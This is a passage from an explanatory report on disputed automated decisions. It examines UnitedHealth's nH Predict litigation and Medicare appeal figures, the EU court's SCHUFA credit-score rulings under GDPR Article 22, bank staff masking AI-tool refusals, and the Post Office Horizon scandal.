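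In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the families have since proposed measuring part of their loss by how much they overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review. This would let them calculate losses for a large group without examining every patient's medical history. UnitedHealth sought to invoke the *filed-rate doctrine*, under which courts generally refuse to award damages that would undo a price filed with a regulator. According to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September, the judge let the company add this defence and gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court had not yet decided whether the families could represent other patients in a class action.

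### The Inspector General's figures

The best recent numbers on denials and appeals come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's Inspector General (HHS OIG). It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests, with rates at individual companies ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

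naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% at insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them.

The Inspector General does not attribute the denials to an algorithm, so the 97% is not necessarily a measure of nH Predict's errors. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using the program for prior authorization in May 2023, more than a year before the month studied. If that is true, the figures provide no evidence against the program, but they still reflect poorly on naviHealth, because its reviewers would have been issuing denials without the program that were nearly always overturned on appeal.

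The lawsuit's best-known numbers are a 90% "error rate" and a 0.2% appeal rate. The plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, and they call this reversal rate the program's error rate. For the 0.2%, they cite a study of plans sold to the general public on the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, which are separate from Medicare Advantage. HEALTH CARE un-covered gives other figures, which cover all types of Medicare Advantage prior authorization.

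| Figures from | Denials covered | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | Admission to skilled nursing facilities, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| HEALTH CARE un-covered | All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2023 | about 12% | over 80% |
| The complaint | Denials of patients' claims, as alleged | 0.2%, from marketplace plans | over 90% |

The Inspector General found an appeal rate 90 times the one in the lawsuit, but patients still left more than four in five denials unchallenged.

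### What 95% can and cannot reveal

Of 1,000 denials at the Inspector General's rates, patients appeal 180. Insurers reverse 171 and uphold nine. The other 820 go untested.

Let *q* be the share of those 820 that an appeal would have reversed. The share of all 1,000 denials that would fail on appeal is then

(171 + 820 × *q*) / 1,000.

| If appeals would reverse this share of the untested denials | This share of all denials would fail |
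|---|---|
| 0% | 17.1% |
| 25% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 58.1% |
| 95% | 95.0% |
| 100% | 99.1% |

The data are consistent with any figure from 17.1% to 99.1%. Getting 95% requires assuming that the patients who didn't appeal had cases as strong as those who did.

There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. Hospital discharge staff may appeal only when the records clearly favour the patient, so the cases that were never appealed would be weaker. Some patients may have accepted a denial because care at home suited them. But the patients with the greatest need may be too ill or confused to appeal, or may have nobody to do it for them, and their cases could be stronger than average.

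A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. Some reversals may rest on documents that arrived only with the appeal, as at the rent fund, and an insurer may find it cheaper to concede than to argue. Insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. So they do not concede every appeal, though they may defend denials more vigorously when the care is more expensive.

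Even the lower limit is serious, since at least 2% of people who asked for a place were wrongly refused or had to submit more evidence to get it. Out of 10,000 requests, the insurers would deny 1,200 and later reverse about 205 of those denials. The HHS OIG concluded only that insurers initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and it raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. It recommended that Medicare's administrators fix the failures in first reviews that lead to so many reversals, but they neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

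With a 95% success rate, an appeal looks worthwhile for almost anyone who still wants the care, so low odds can't explain why so few patients appealed. But patients receive a letter saying that the care is unnecessary, and the letter need not mention how often such decisions are overturned on appeal. They also have to decide while ill, and sometimes while a hospital is waiting to discharge them.

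### Medicare's rules on algorithms

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued tighter rules for private insurers in April 2023, and they took effect in January 2024. Insurers must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and may add their own only where those criteria are incomplete. They must judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

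In February 2024, CMS issued guidance applying the rules to a case very like Lokken's. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care.

The rules took effect after Lokken lost his coverage in 2022 but before the insurers issued the denials that the Inspector General studied. Requiring a clinician to review each denial evidently did not stop insurers from issuing many that they would reverse when asked. The rules also cover the grounds for a decision in much more detail than how a case reaches the person who makes it.

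### How routing shapes a denial that a clinician signs

Suppose 1,000 nursing-home patients all still need care, and a careful medical director wrongly denies one in ten of the cases she reviews. If coordinators refer 100 patients to her, ten wrongly lose their coverage. If optimistic forecasts move review dates earlier and coordinators refer 600, 60 wrongly lose it. The director is equally careful in both situations and never sees a forecast. UnitedHealth could therefore be right that its doctors do not rely on nH Predict, even if the program greatly affects how many patients lose coverage.

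Repeated reviews have a similar effect. If a patient who needs four more weeks of care is reviewed every week, and each review carries a 10% chance of a mistaken denial, her chance of keeping her coverage throughout is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With a single review it would be 90%. A forecast that is too short will cause more reviews of people who are still ill. Scheduling reviews is not improper in itself, since someone has to choose the dates and Medicare already requires nursing homes to assess patients periodically.

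UnitedHealth says that naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators working on continuing stays and 122 medical directors. Coordinators choose which cases the directors see, so the directors can't correct mistakes in the others. This arrangement can also help patients, since a coordinator can approve more days without asking a doctor. Its effect depends on which cases coordinators approve themselves, and a target tied to the predicted length of stay would give them a reason to approve fewer long stays.

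Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system in which the routing of claims allegedly almost entirely determined whether they were denied. The system, PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether Cigna covers a procedure for the diagnosis on the claim. According to the complaint, as described by HEALTH CARE un-covered, PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna says PxDx is a simple code-matching tool that uses no AI and applies only after patients have been treated.

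If the allegation is true, the software's sorting settled the outcome, whether or not PxDx counts as AI, because a doctor who signs one denial a second cannot be reading the files. The system could still be accurate if the list of covered diagnoses is sound and the codes are right. But if a doctor entered the wrong code, someone would need to open the patient's file to catch the error, and nobody would unless the patient complained. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that members of Cigna plans asked a California court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue over automated denials on behalf of 3 million people.

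In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot of software-assisted review in traditional Medicare, which has required little prior authorization. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports fewer than 400,000 prior authorization reviews there in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Only a clinician may refuse a request.

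CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for measures of quality. That gives them a reason to find waste, but also to have the software approve fewer requests immediately and send more to a clinician. A mistaken refusal should at least be easier to correct than Lokken's was, because a provider can resubmit a refused request any number of times, and most of these patients can wait at home for the answer without running up a nursing-home bill.

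## A credit score that settles loan applications

UnitedHealth says that its doctors end patients' coverage and that nH Predict only helps to schedule reviews. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, similarly argued in the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court rejected that argument and held that a credit score can itself be a decision if lenders rely on it strongly enough.

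### A refusal at 85.96%

SCHUFA is a private company that sells information about people's creditworthiness to banks and other businesses. Its scores estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. It calculates a score by assigning the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as others in the group have.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman, called OQ, who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its business partners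 made the actual decisions about contracts.

OQ's score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a legal commentary on the case. If we read that figure as her probability of repaying, about 86 of every 100 people like her would repay and 14 would not. A lender could still have a sound reason to refuse them all. Suppose it earns €600 on each loan that is repaid and loses €5,000 on each loan that is not. On 100 loans to this group, it would earn €51,600 and lose €70,000. To break even, it would need customers with about an 89% chance of repaying.

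These invented figures give SCHUFA's defence some force, because they show that the lender decides how much risk to accept after SCHUFA has estimated it. If the lender charged more interest and earned €900 on each repaid loan, it would break even at a score of about 85%, and OQ would qualify with an unchanged score.

This division of labour, though, meant that OQ couldn't get a full explanation for her rejection from either the lender or SCHUFA. The lender knew its cut-off but presumably not how SCHUFA had calculated her score of 85.96%, and SCHUFA refused to tell her.

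She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, having found no proof that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on scoring. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law. The Court of Justice answered on 7 December 2023, more than five years after her complaint and too late for any ruling to get her the loan when she had wanted it. By then SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score.

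### What Article 22 prohibits

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes *profiling*, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, behaviour or economic situation.

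Although the article describes a right, the Court reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The lender must therefore obey the rule even when a borrower blames herself for a refusal and never objects.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may take an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the first and third exceptions, the company must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under the second, the authorising law must provide suitable safeguards, and the Court held that these include the same three protections.

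People subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about its likely consequences for them. If SCHUFA's score was only preparation for someone else's decision, SCHUFA did not owe OQ any of this.

### Why the Court treated the score as a decision

The Court found three conditions in Article 22. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

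On the first condition, the Court held that the word "decision" in the GDPR is broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It readily found the second condition met, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the question from Wiesbaden described the calculation as automated. For the third, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court reasoned that a score with that effect at least affects the person significantly.

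Verfassungsblog calls the order of this reasoning curious. The Court answered the difficult question, whether a score counts as a decision, while discussing effects, although nobody doubted that refusing credit has a significant effect.

Whether the decision was "solely" automated also depends on which act counts as the decision. A bank employee may have taken part in refusing the loan, so Article 22 might not apply if the refusal is the decision. If the score is the decision, the employee becomes involved only after it has been made, so her involvement cannot take it outside the article. By treating the score as the decision, the Court avoided the question of how much an employee must do for a decision to count as human.

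The Court's second argument was that ruling the other way would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22, leaving a "lacuna in legal protection". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its logic. The bank might have that duty, but it generally would not have the information. A bank that wanted to avoid giving explanations could, for example, buy its scores from a separate company and have an employee formally approve the outcome.

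Calling the score a decision may be a larger remedy than this gap in information required, because it makes the scoring itself unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. Legislators could instead require credit agencies to explain their scores, or banks could insist on explanations in their contracts with the agencies. But a duty to explain would not by itself have given OQ a way to dispute the score with a person who could change it.

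Even after the ruling, an applicant may need to persuade two companies. Suppose SCHUFA has recorded someone else's debt under her name. An employee of SCHUFA can correct the score, but only the bank can grant the loan, and its employees may not be able to see the mistake. The Court did not decide whether the bank's own refusal was also an automated decision, so its ruling does not oblige the bank to reopen the application once SCHUFA has corrected the score.

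### How much reliance is enough

Under the ruling, a score is a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it, but the Court did not define "strongly". The case was easy because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, which made it plainly binding in practice. The answer is much less clear if a bank lends to a fifth of the applicants with low scores, or if a low score only raises the interest rate.

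A high refusal rate can also give the false impression that the score decides applications. Suppose two banks each refuse 95% of applicants who score below 90%. The first refuses them because of the score. The second looks only at income and debts, but refuses most of the same people because those with low scores tend to have low incomes and large debts. Only the first bank's refusal rate would jump at the cut-off, since applicants just above and just below it have almost identical finances.

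| Share of applicants refused | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| All scores below 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Scores from 89% to just under 90% | 94% | 30% |
| Scores from 90% to just under 91% | 27% | 28% |

At the first bank, the refusal rate jumps when the score crosses 90%, although very little else about the applicants changes, which is good evidence that the score settles the outcome. The second bank's refusal rate barely jumps, so the score probably doesn't settle the outcome there. A regulator could make this comparison from a bank's files, but an applicant like OQ can't, because she has only her own refusal.

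The same score would therefore be a decision when the first bank bought it but not when the second did. This is a problem in practice because, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, an agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how its customers will use the score. The commentary adds that employers, insurers and landlords also use such scores, perhaps in quite different ways.

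One solution it considers is to treat every score from a credit agency as a decision. It points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score on request, for a reasonable fee, along with the main factors that lowered it, whatever the score is later used for. But the American rule is a duty to disclose, whereas treating every score as a decision under Article 22 would prohibit even scores that hardly influence anyone, unless an exception applied. A general duty to disclose would give people the information they need to find mistakes, and would avoid the argument about what counts as "strongly".

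The current test also gives lenders and agencies a reason to show that employees weigh other factors. Banks could respond by giving staff time to read applications and permission to approve people with low scores, which Article 22 ought to encourage. If they only add a sentence to the staff manual, the loan officer is in the same position as the caseworker at the rent fund. Figures on how often staff approve applicants just below the cut-off would help a regulator tell which change a bank has made.

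The ruling also fits some of the report's other cases better than others. The Court worried about a gap because three parties were involved. The rent fund both runs its software and refuses the tenant, so it can't say that another organisation made the decision or holds the reasons. It would instead say that its caseworker decided, which raises the question of human involvement that the Court did not have to answer.

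### What an agency has to explain

A right to meaningful information is of little use if an agency can satisfy it with a vague paragraph. The Court addressed this problem on 27 February 2025 in another credit case, C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough.

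The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The Court suggested that an agency might meet the duty by telling a person how far different data would have changed the result. This right comes from the GDPR and is separate from the right to an explanation in the EU's newer AI Act.

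Suppose an agency tells OQ that her score would have been 91% instead of 86% if her records had not contained an unpaid phone bill. If the bill is hers, she has learned how to improve her score, but if she never had the phone contract, she has found a mistake that she can dispute. An explanation that mentioned only things she could change, such as her number of credit cards, would show her how to improve her score but might not reveal the mistake. It therefore matters that people can also find out which data the agency used.

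Explanations of this kind are limited when one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan. The agency can say what would have raised the score to 91%, but only the lender can say whether that would have been enough.

On trade secrets, the Court ruled that if an agency believes an explanation would reveal protected information, it must submit that information to the regulator or court. The regulator or court, not the agency, then weighs the agency's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. National law cannot impose a blanket denial of access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

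SCHUFA's reply to OQ that its weightings were a trade secret would therefore no longer be enough on its own to justify withholding them. But people still have to bring a complaint before anyone weighs the interests, and argue for the release of information they haven't seen. Few would do that over a €10 phone contract. The rulings will help many other people only if agencies change the explanations they give to everyone.

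### The German rules on scoring

Because its score was a decision, SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions to Article 22. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis in national law, Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, and had serious doubts about it. Paragraph 31 regulates how businesses use scores but not how agencies create them. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether it was a valid basis. If it was not, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and breaking the prohibition in Article 22.

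The paragraph requires scores to use a recognised statistical method and demonstrably relevant data, and forbids scores based only on addresses. It also limits which unpaid debts can count against someone. One way a debt can count is if the creditor has sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and has warned the debtor that a credit agency might take the debt into account. The debtor must also not have contested the claim.

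Under that rule, failing to dispute a bill can lower a person's score. Suppose a gym bills two women €80 for a month after they ended their memberships. One replies that she owes nothing, while the other throws the letters away because €80 isn't worth an argument. After the reminders, only the second woman's debt can count against her under the rule, although neither owed the money. The first could still be affected if, for example, the gym won a court judgment against her.

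A separate route covers debts that the person has expressly acknowledged, so it is risky to try to gain time by signing whatever a creditor sends. A tenant who accepts a repayment plan to keep her file open may find that the form includes an acknowledgement of the debt. If she then falls behind, the creditor would not need to show that she had stayed silent. Disputing the claim in writing could therefore protect her with future lenders as well as in the present dispute.

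In February 2024 the German government proposed a new rule on scoring. It would have given agencies a clearer legal basis but banned them from using some data, such as addresses and information from social networks. Parliament did not pass the bill before the governing coalition collapsed that November. In OQ's case, the Wiesbaden court reportedly sided with her in late 2025 and found SCHUFA's explanation inadequate.

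SCHUFA announced a simpler score, from 100 to 999 points, built from twelve criteria that consumers can look up. This should make errors easier to find, because consumers can check each entry against their own records. But a simple score can still be a poor prediction, and the published criteria do not show where each lender sets its cut-off.

### Attempts to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data and technology. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also have specified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

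The second change would probably have mattered more. Under the present wording, a customer can argue that a lender's automated refusal was not "necessary", since an employee could have read the application. The proposal would have removed that objection to automation, though the customer could still have contested the decision. It is less clear that SCHUFA would have benefited, because it has no contract with the consumers it scores.

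The change met resistance among member states, whose governments negotiate in the Council of the EU. The Council's presidency circulated a revised draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February. The first Council draft appears to have dropped the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had opposed the proposal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also reports that the draft no longer contained the proposal to weaken the article.

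The Council agreed and announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not list Article 22 among the GDPR changes, which include clarifying when data count as pseudonymised and extending the deadline for reporting data breaches. The omission is consistent with the February draft, but it is weak evidence because a summary can leave out a change of a few words. Only the mandate's wording can show whether the Council kept the article exactly as it was.

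The European Parliament and the Council have an equal say on the package, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, so the Parliament could still revive the Commission's idea. The Parliament had not yet agreed its position when the Council announced its own, and negotiations between the two could not begin until the Parliament did, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until they adopt a new law, the current Article 22 and the Court's two rulings apply.

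### Staff who must explain decisions they cannot change

The Court's rulings concern explanations that people request, usually in writing and after the decision. Many applicants first hear the reasons from an employee who had no part in the decision and may not understand it. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *Let Me Explain*, studied such employees at a large German bank, a plant-breeding company, and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. Management at each had introduced an AI tool whose decisions staff could not easily overrule but had to present to others.

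At the bank, loan consultants used to decide on applications themselves and could, for example, approve a borderline customer at a higher interest rate. From 2017 they only entered the customer's data and clicked a button. When the tool refused a loan, it produced a page of reasons, which often puzzled the consultants. One described an applicant who was refused for an "unstable financial situation" despite having an above-average income and no debts.

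The consultants worried that customers would see no point in talking to them if the software did everything. So they kept the page from customers, sometimes by not turning the screen towards them, and gave reasons drawn from their own experience. Mayer and colleagues call this *masking*. One consultant said it was convenient to blame a new income threshold on inflation or the currency market, and asked, "How should the customer know?"

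Masking makes it very hard to object, because the customer responds to the wrong reason. In one meeting the researchers observed, a consultant blamed a refusal on the customer's credit history. The customer was surprised and said he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about, and the customer gave up. If he had requested his credit file and found nothing wrong, he would have disproved the consultant's explanation without learning why the tool had refused him.

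Article 22 might have given the customer a right to human intervention, since the bank's own software had made the decision. The consultant was the obvious person to ask but had no power to change the result. Unless the bank directed such requests to someone else, the customer would have spoken to a human without getting any of the protection the article is meant to provide.

The consultants had little reason to stop masking. Customers typically applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years, and they often assumed that the consultant knew best. Those who were unconvinced tended to try another bank instead of complaining. That makes sense if the other bank assesses applicants differently, but if both banks rely on the same agency's score, the customer may be refused again for the same hidden reason.

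The plant company's staff began in the same way. They had judged seed quality by eye and hand until the company installed machines that examined and sorted the seeds at once. When the shipping managers asked why a machine had rejected so many seeds, the staff blamed the colour without knowing whether this was the reason. Unlike the bank's customers, the managers came back and complained that they needed specific information to decide which country should get each batch.

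The sorters responded by studying the machines' images and comparing them with how the seeds later grew. At weekly meetings, they showed the managers the images and explained which patterns might mean, for example, that some plants would come up late. Mayer and colleagues call this *enhancing*, because staff add their own knowledge to the tool's output. Of the four practices in the study, it gives the client the most information for questioning a result. A manager who can see the image and hear what it may mean can ask whether the defect matters for this buyer, or point out that earlier seeds with the same pattern grew well.

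A better explanation can also be used to reject someone else's complaint. When buyers complained about seeds, the managers asked the sorters for evidence that the seeds had been good, and in some cases used it to refuse a refund. The refusals may have been right, but the buyers did not attend the weekly meetings, and the study does not report whether they could get someone independent of the seller to interpret the images.

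At the consumer goods firm, senior managers had often dismissed the recruiters' choice of candidates, so the recruiters welcomed a tool that seemed objective. They practised *showcasing*: presenting the tool's scores and graphs prominently and leaving out their own judgement. At first this made the managers less inclined to object. One said of the candidates who had been selected that "these people must have something". His confidence, a clear instance of AI authority, came from the amount of data and the number of selection rounds, neither of which shows that the tool picks good employees.

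Showcasing at least leaves the output in view, so a client can question it, and over time the managers did. One asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad and, when told it was low, asked why. The recruiters then spent four months working with the tool's developers to make its reports easier to interpret, a practice the study calls *calibrating*. The new reports compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees and included suggested interview questions about the traits on which the candidate scored badly.

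The reports let the managers ask more precise questions about a candidate, but they also made the tool harder to dispute. The recruiters had chosen the groups of employees used for comparison and written the descriptions of the scores, yet the reports seemed to come from the software alone. A manager who didn't know that the recruiters had chosen the comparison groups would be unlikely to ask whether they were the right ones.

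Mayer and colleagues did not count objections, so we can only infer how each practice affected them from what clients learned and how they reacted. The study is mainly about how experts keep their authority, and it counts a client's greater willingness to accept a decision as a success. But greater acceptance is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps people contest decisions. Suppose that 20 of 100 refusals are wrong and that a new explanation cuts the number of objections from 30 to 15. This is an improvement if the 15 people who still object are among the 20 who were wrongly refused, but a serious failure if the explanation mainly stopped those 20 from objecting.

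The bank was the only organization whose clients were also the people the decisions were about. At the consumer goods firm, the decisions were about job candidates. Candidates who reached an interview could at least respond to their scores. One manager told a candidate that the AI had rated her low on openness to experience and asked for an example of leaving her comfort zone. The tool had already screened out other candidates before any interview, and the recruiters no longer saw CVs or motivation letters, so they had little information that could reveal a mistake.

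## The Post Office's Horizon system and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, which Britain's Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999, is accounting software, not AI. It recorded transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. Its figures were binding in practice because the Post Office's contract made the people who ran branches pay for losses, English law presumed that computers worked, and an engineer from Fujitsu, the supplier, vouched for the system in court.

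Many of the losses Horizon recorded did not exist. A public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams found that about 1,000 people had been convicted and around 10,000 were eligible for compensation, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Most people eligible for compensation therefore had no conviction, and the Post Office had not needed a criminal court to hold Horizon's figures against them.

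### How a shortfall became a debt

Most Post Office branches are run by sub-postmasters, who are self-employed and work under contract. At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster counts the cash and stock and enters the totals in Horizon. Suppose Horizon calculates that she should have £60,000 and she counts £56,000. The screen shows a shortfall of £4,000, which means only that the two figures differ. Someone may have stolen the money, she may have mistyped an amount, or the software may have recorded a transaction twice.

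The Post Office's older standard contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for any losses their assistants caused. A shortfall caused by a software fault fits neither category, but in practice the Post Office treated shortfalls that sub-postmasters couldn't explain as losses they had to make good.

Until 2005, a subpostmaster could ask to move a disputed sum into a suspense account while someone looked into it. The Post Office then removed this option, which left her to put in her own money or "settle centrally". Settling centrally moved the sum to a central account, where the Post Office treated it as her debt. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure. She could telephone a helpline, but she still had to complete the accounts before the branch could start a new period and go on trading.

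A sub-postmaster who refused to accept the figure could therefore lose her branch, and often the savings she had put into it. The Post Office also threatened to prosecute sub-postmasters to make them cover shortfalls, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*.

### How payment and signature became admissions

English law generally holds an agent to the accounts she gives the person she acts for, unless she can show they are wrong. This rule is sensible when the agent keeps the books herself, but the Post Office applied it to accounts that its own software had largely produced.

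In 2007 the Post Office won a High Court case against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire who had repeatedly called the helpline about his losses. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. Castleton could not afford a lawyer and failed to do so. The judge concluded that Horizon must have been working properly and ordered him to pay about £26,000. He was also liable for the Post Office's £321,000 legal costs, which bankrupted him.

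Castleton would have saved £26,000 by winning, but losing meant he owed an extra £321,000. If he had known both sums beforehand, paying would have been the better choice on purely financial grounds. Leaving aside his counterclaim, fighting was worthwhile only if his chance of success exceeded 321/347, or about 93%. Many sub-postmasters who believed Horizon was wrong had good reason to pay quietly.

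Some subpostmasters who couldn't pay a shortfall declared cash they did not have, so that the accounts would balance and they could open the next morning. This gave the Post Office grounds to charge them with false accounting, even if the original shortfall had never existed.

The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting. She had to repay the money, and the deal prevented her from blaming Horizon. The court record would therefore have shown a confession and no complaint about the software.

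Records like these could make Horizon look reliable. Suppose 100 sub-postmasters each face a false shortfall. Seventy pay, 20 plead guilty to some offence, and ten fight in court, of whom nine lose. The Post Office could truthfully report that 99 of the 100 cases ended in payment, a guilty plea or a court decision against the sub-postmaster, even though Horizon's figure was wrong in every case.

### The presumption in English law

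English courts have long presumed that familiar devices, such as speedometers and traffic lights, are working unless there is evidence that they aren't. Parliament took a stricter approach to computers in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Under section 69, a court could admit a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only if the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate.

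In 1995 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, asked prosecutors and others whether to drop this requirement. The Post Office's criminal lawyers replied that it was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", Computer Weekly reports, and supported a presumption that the computer was working properly. The commission recommended repeal in 1997. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the common-law presumption took its place in 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Horizon was being introduced in Post Office branches by then.

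The commission had relied partly on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by bad data entry. A Horizon bug that affected about 60 branches in 2010 fit neither description. If a sub-postmaster cancelled at a certain point while dealing with a discrepancy, the discrepancy vanished from the branch's screen but stayed in the central records. She would think her accounts balanced while the Post Office's records showed a loss.

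In principle, the presumption is easy to overcome. The Ministry explains that once there is evidence that the software may not have been working correctly, whoever relies on its output has to prove that it was. The prosecution must also still prove guilt. But a sub-postmaster accused of theft usually had no evidence of a fault except the shortfall itself. The rest was in error logs and transaction records held by Fujitsu or the Post Office, and to get these she had to know that she needed them and say what she was looking for.

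The presumption can also lead courts to misjudge probability. If 10,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, they produce 120,000 sets a year. If the software wrongly shows a large shortfall in one set in 2,000, and someone steals a similar sum in one set in 4,000, there will be 60 false shortfalls and 30 real thefts. The software is right 99.95% of the time, yet two-thirds of the shortfalls it reports are false. A court told only the software's overall reliability has the wrong figure, because prosecutors choose cases in which the software has reported a loss.

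It is harder to say how many convictions the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office itself "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall as a certain loss. A rule can still have an effect when nobody quotes it, because lawyers who know they need not prove that a computer works properly are less likely to investigate it. But judges and juries might have believed Horizon without the presumption, so abolishing the rule would not necessarily have saved the defendants.

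### The supplier's expert and the missing records

Seema Misra's trial in 2010 shows how hard it was to challenge Horizon even with lawyers and an expert. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, accused her of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Her expert suggested ways the software might have gone wrong but lacked the records to show that any of them had happened. The prosecution called Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who knew the system in detail. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison for 15 months while she was pregnant.

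Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed the bug that hid discrepancies from branches. According to a note of their meeting, it could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data, and give branches "ammunition" to blame the system. The Post Office did not disclose the bug to Misra. It may not have caused her shortfall, but disclosing it would have shown the jury that Horizon could misstate a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster noticing.

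Expert witnesses in England owe a duty to the court that overrides their loyalty to whoever pays them, and they must disclose facts that weaken their opinion. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that Jenkins had broken this duty by failing to mention bugs he knew about. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood an expert's duties. Whatever his intentions, the courts were relying on an employee of the company that had built Horizon for their knowledge of the system.

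The Post Office kept Clarke's advice from the people it had convicted, and they learned of it only during the appeals some seven years later. In many prosecutions, it had also failed to obtain or disclose Fujitsu's detailed transaction records. Misra could not have asked a judge to order the release of a meeting note that she didn't know existed, whereas SCHUFA openly refused to reveal its weightings, saying they were trade secrets, so a court could rule on that refusal.

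### How the courts came to reject Horizon's figures

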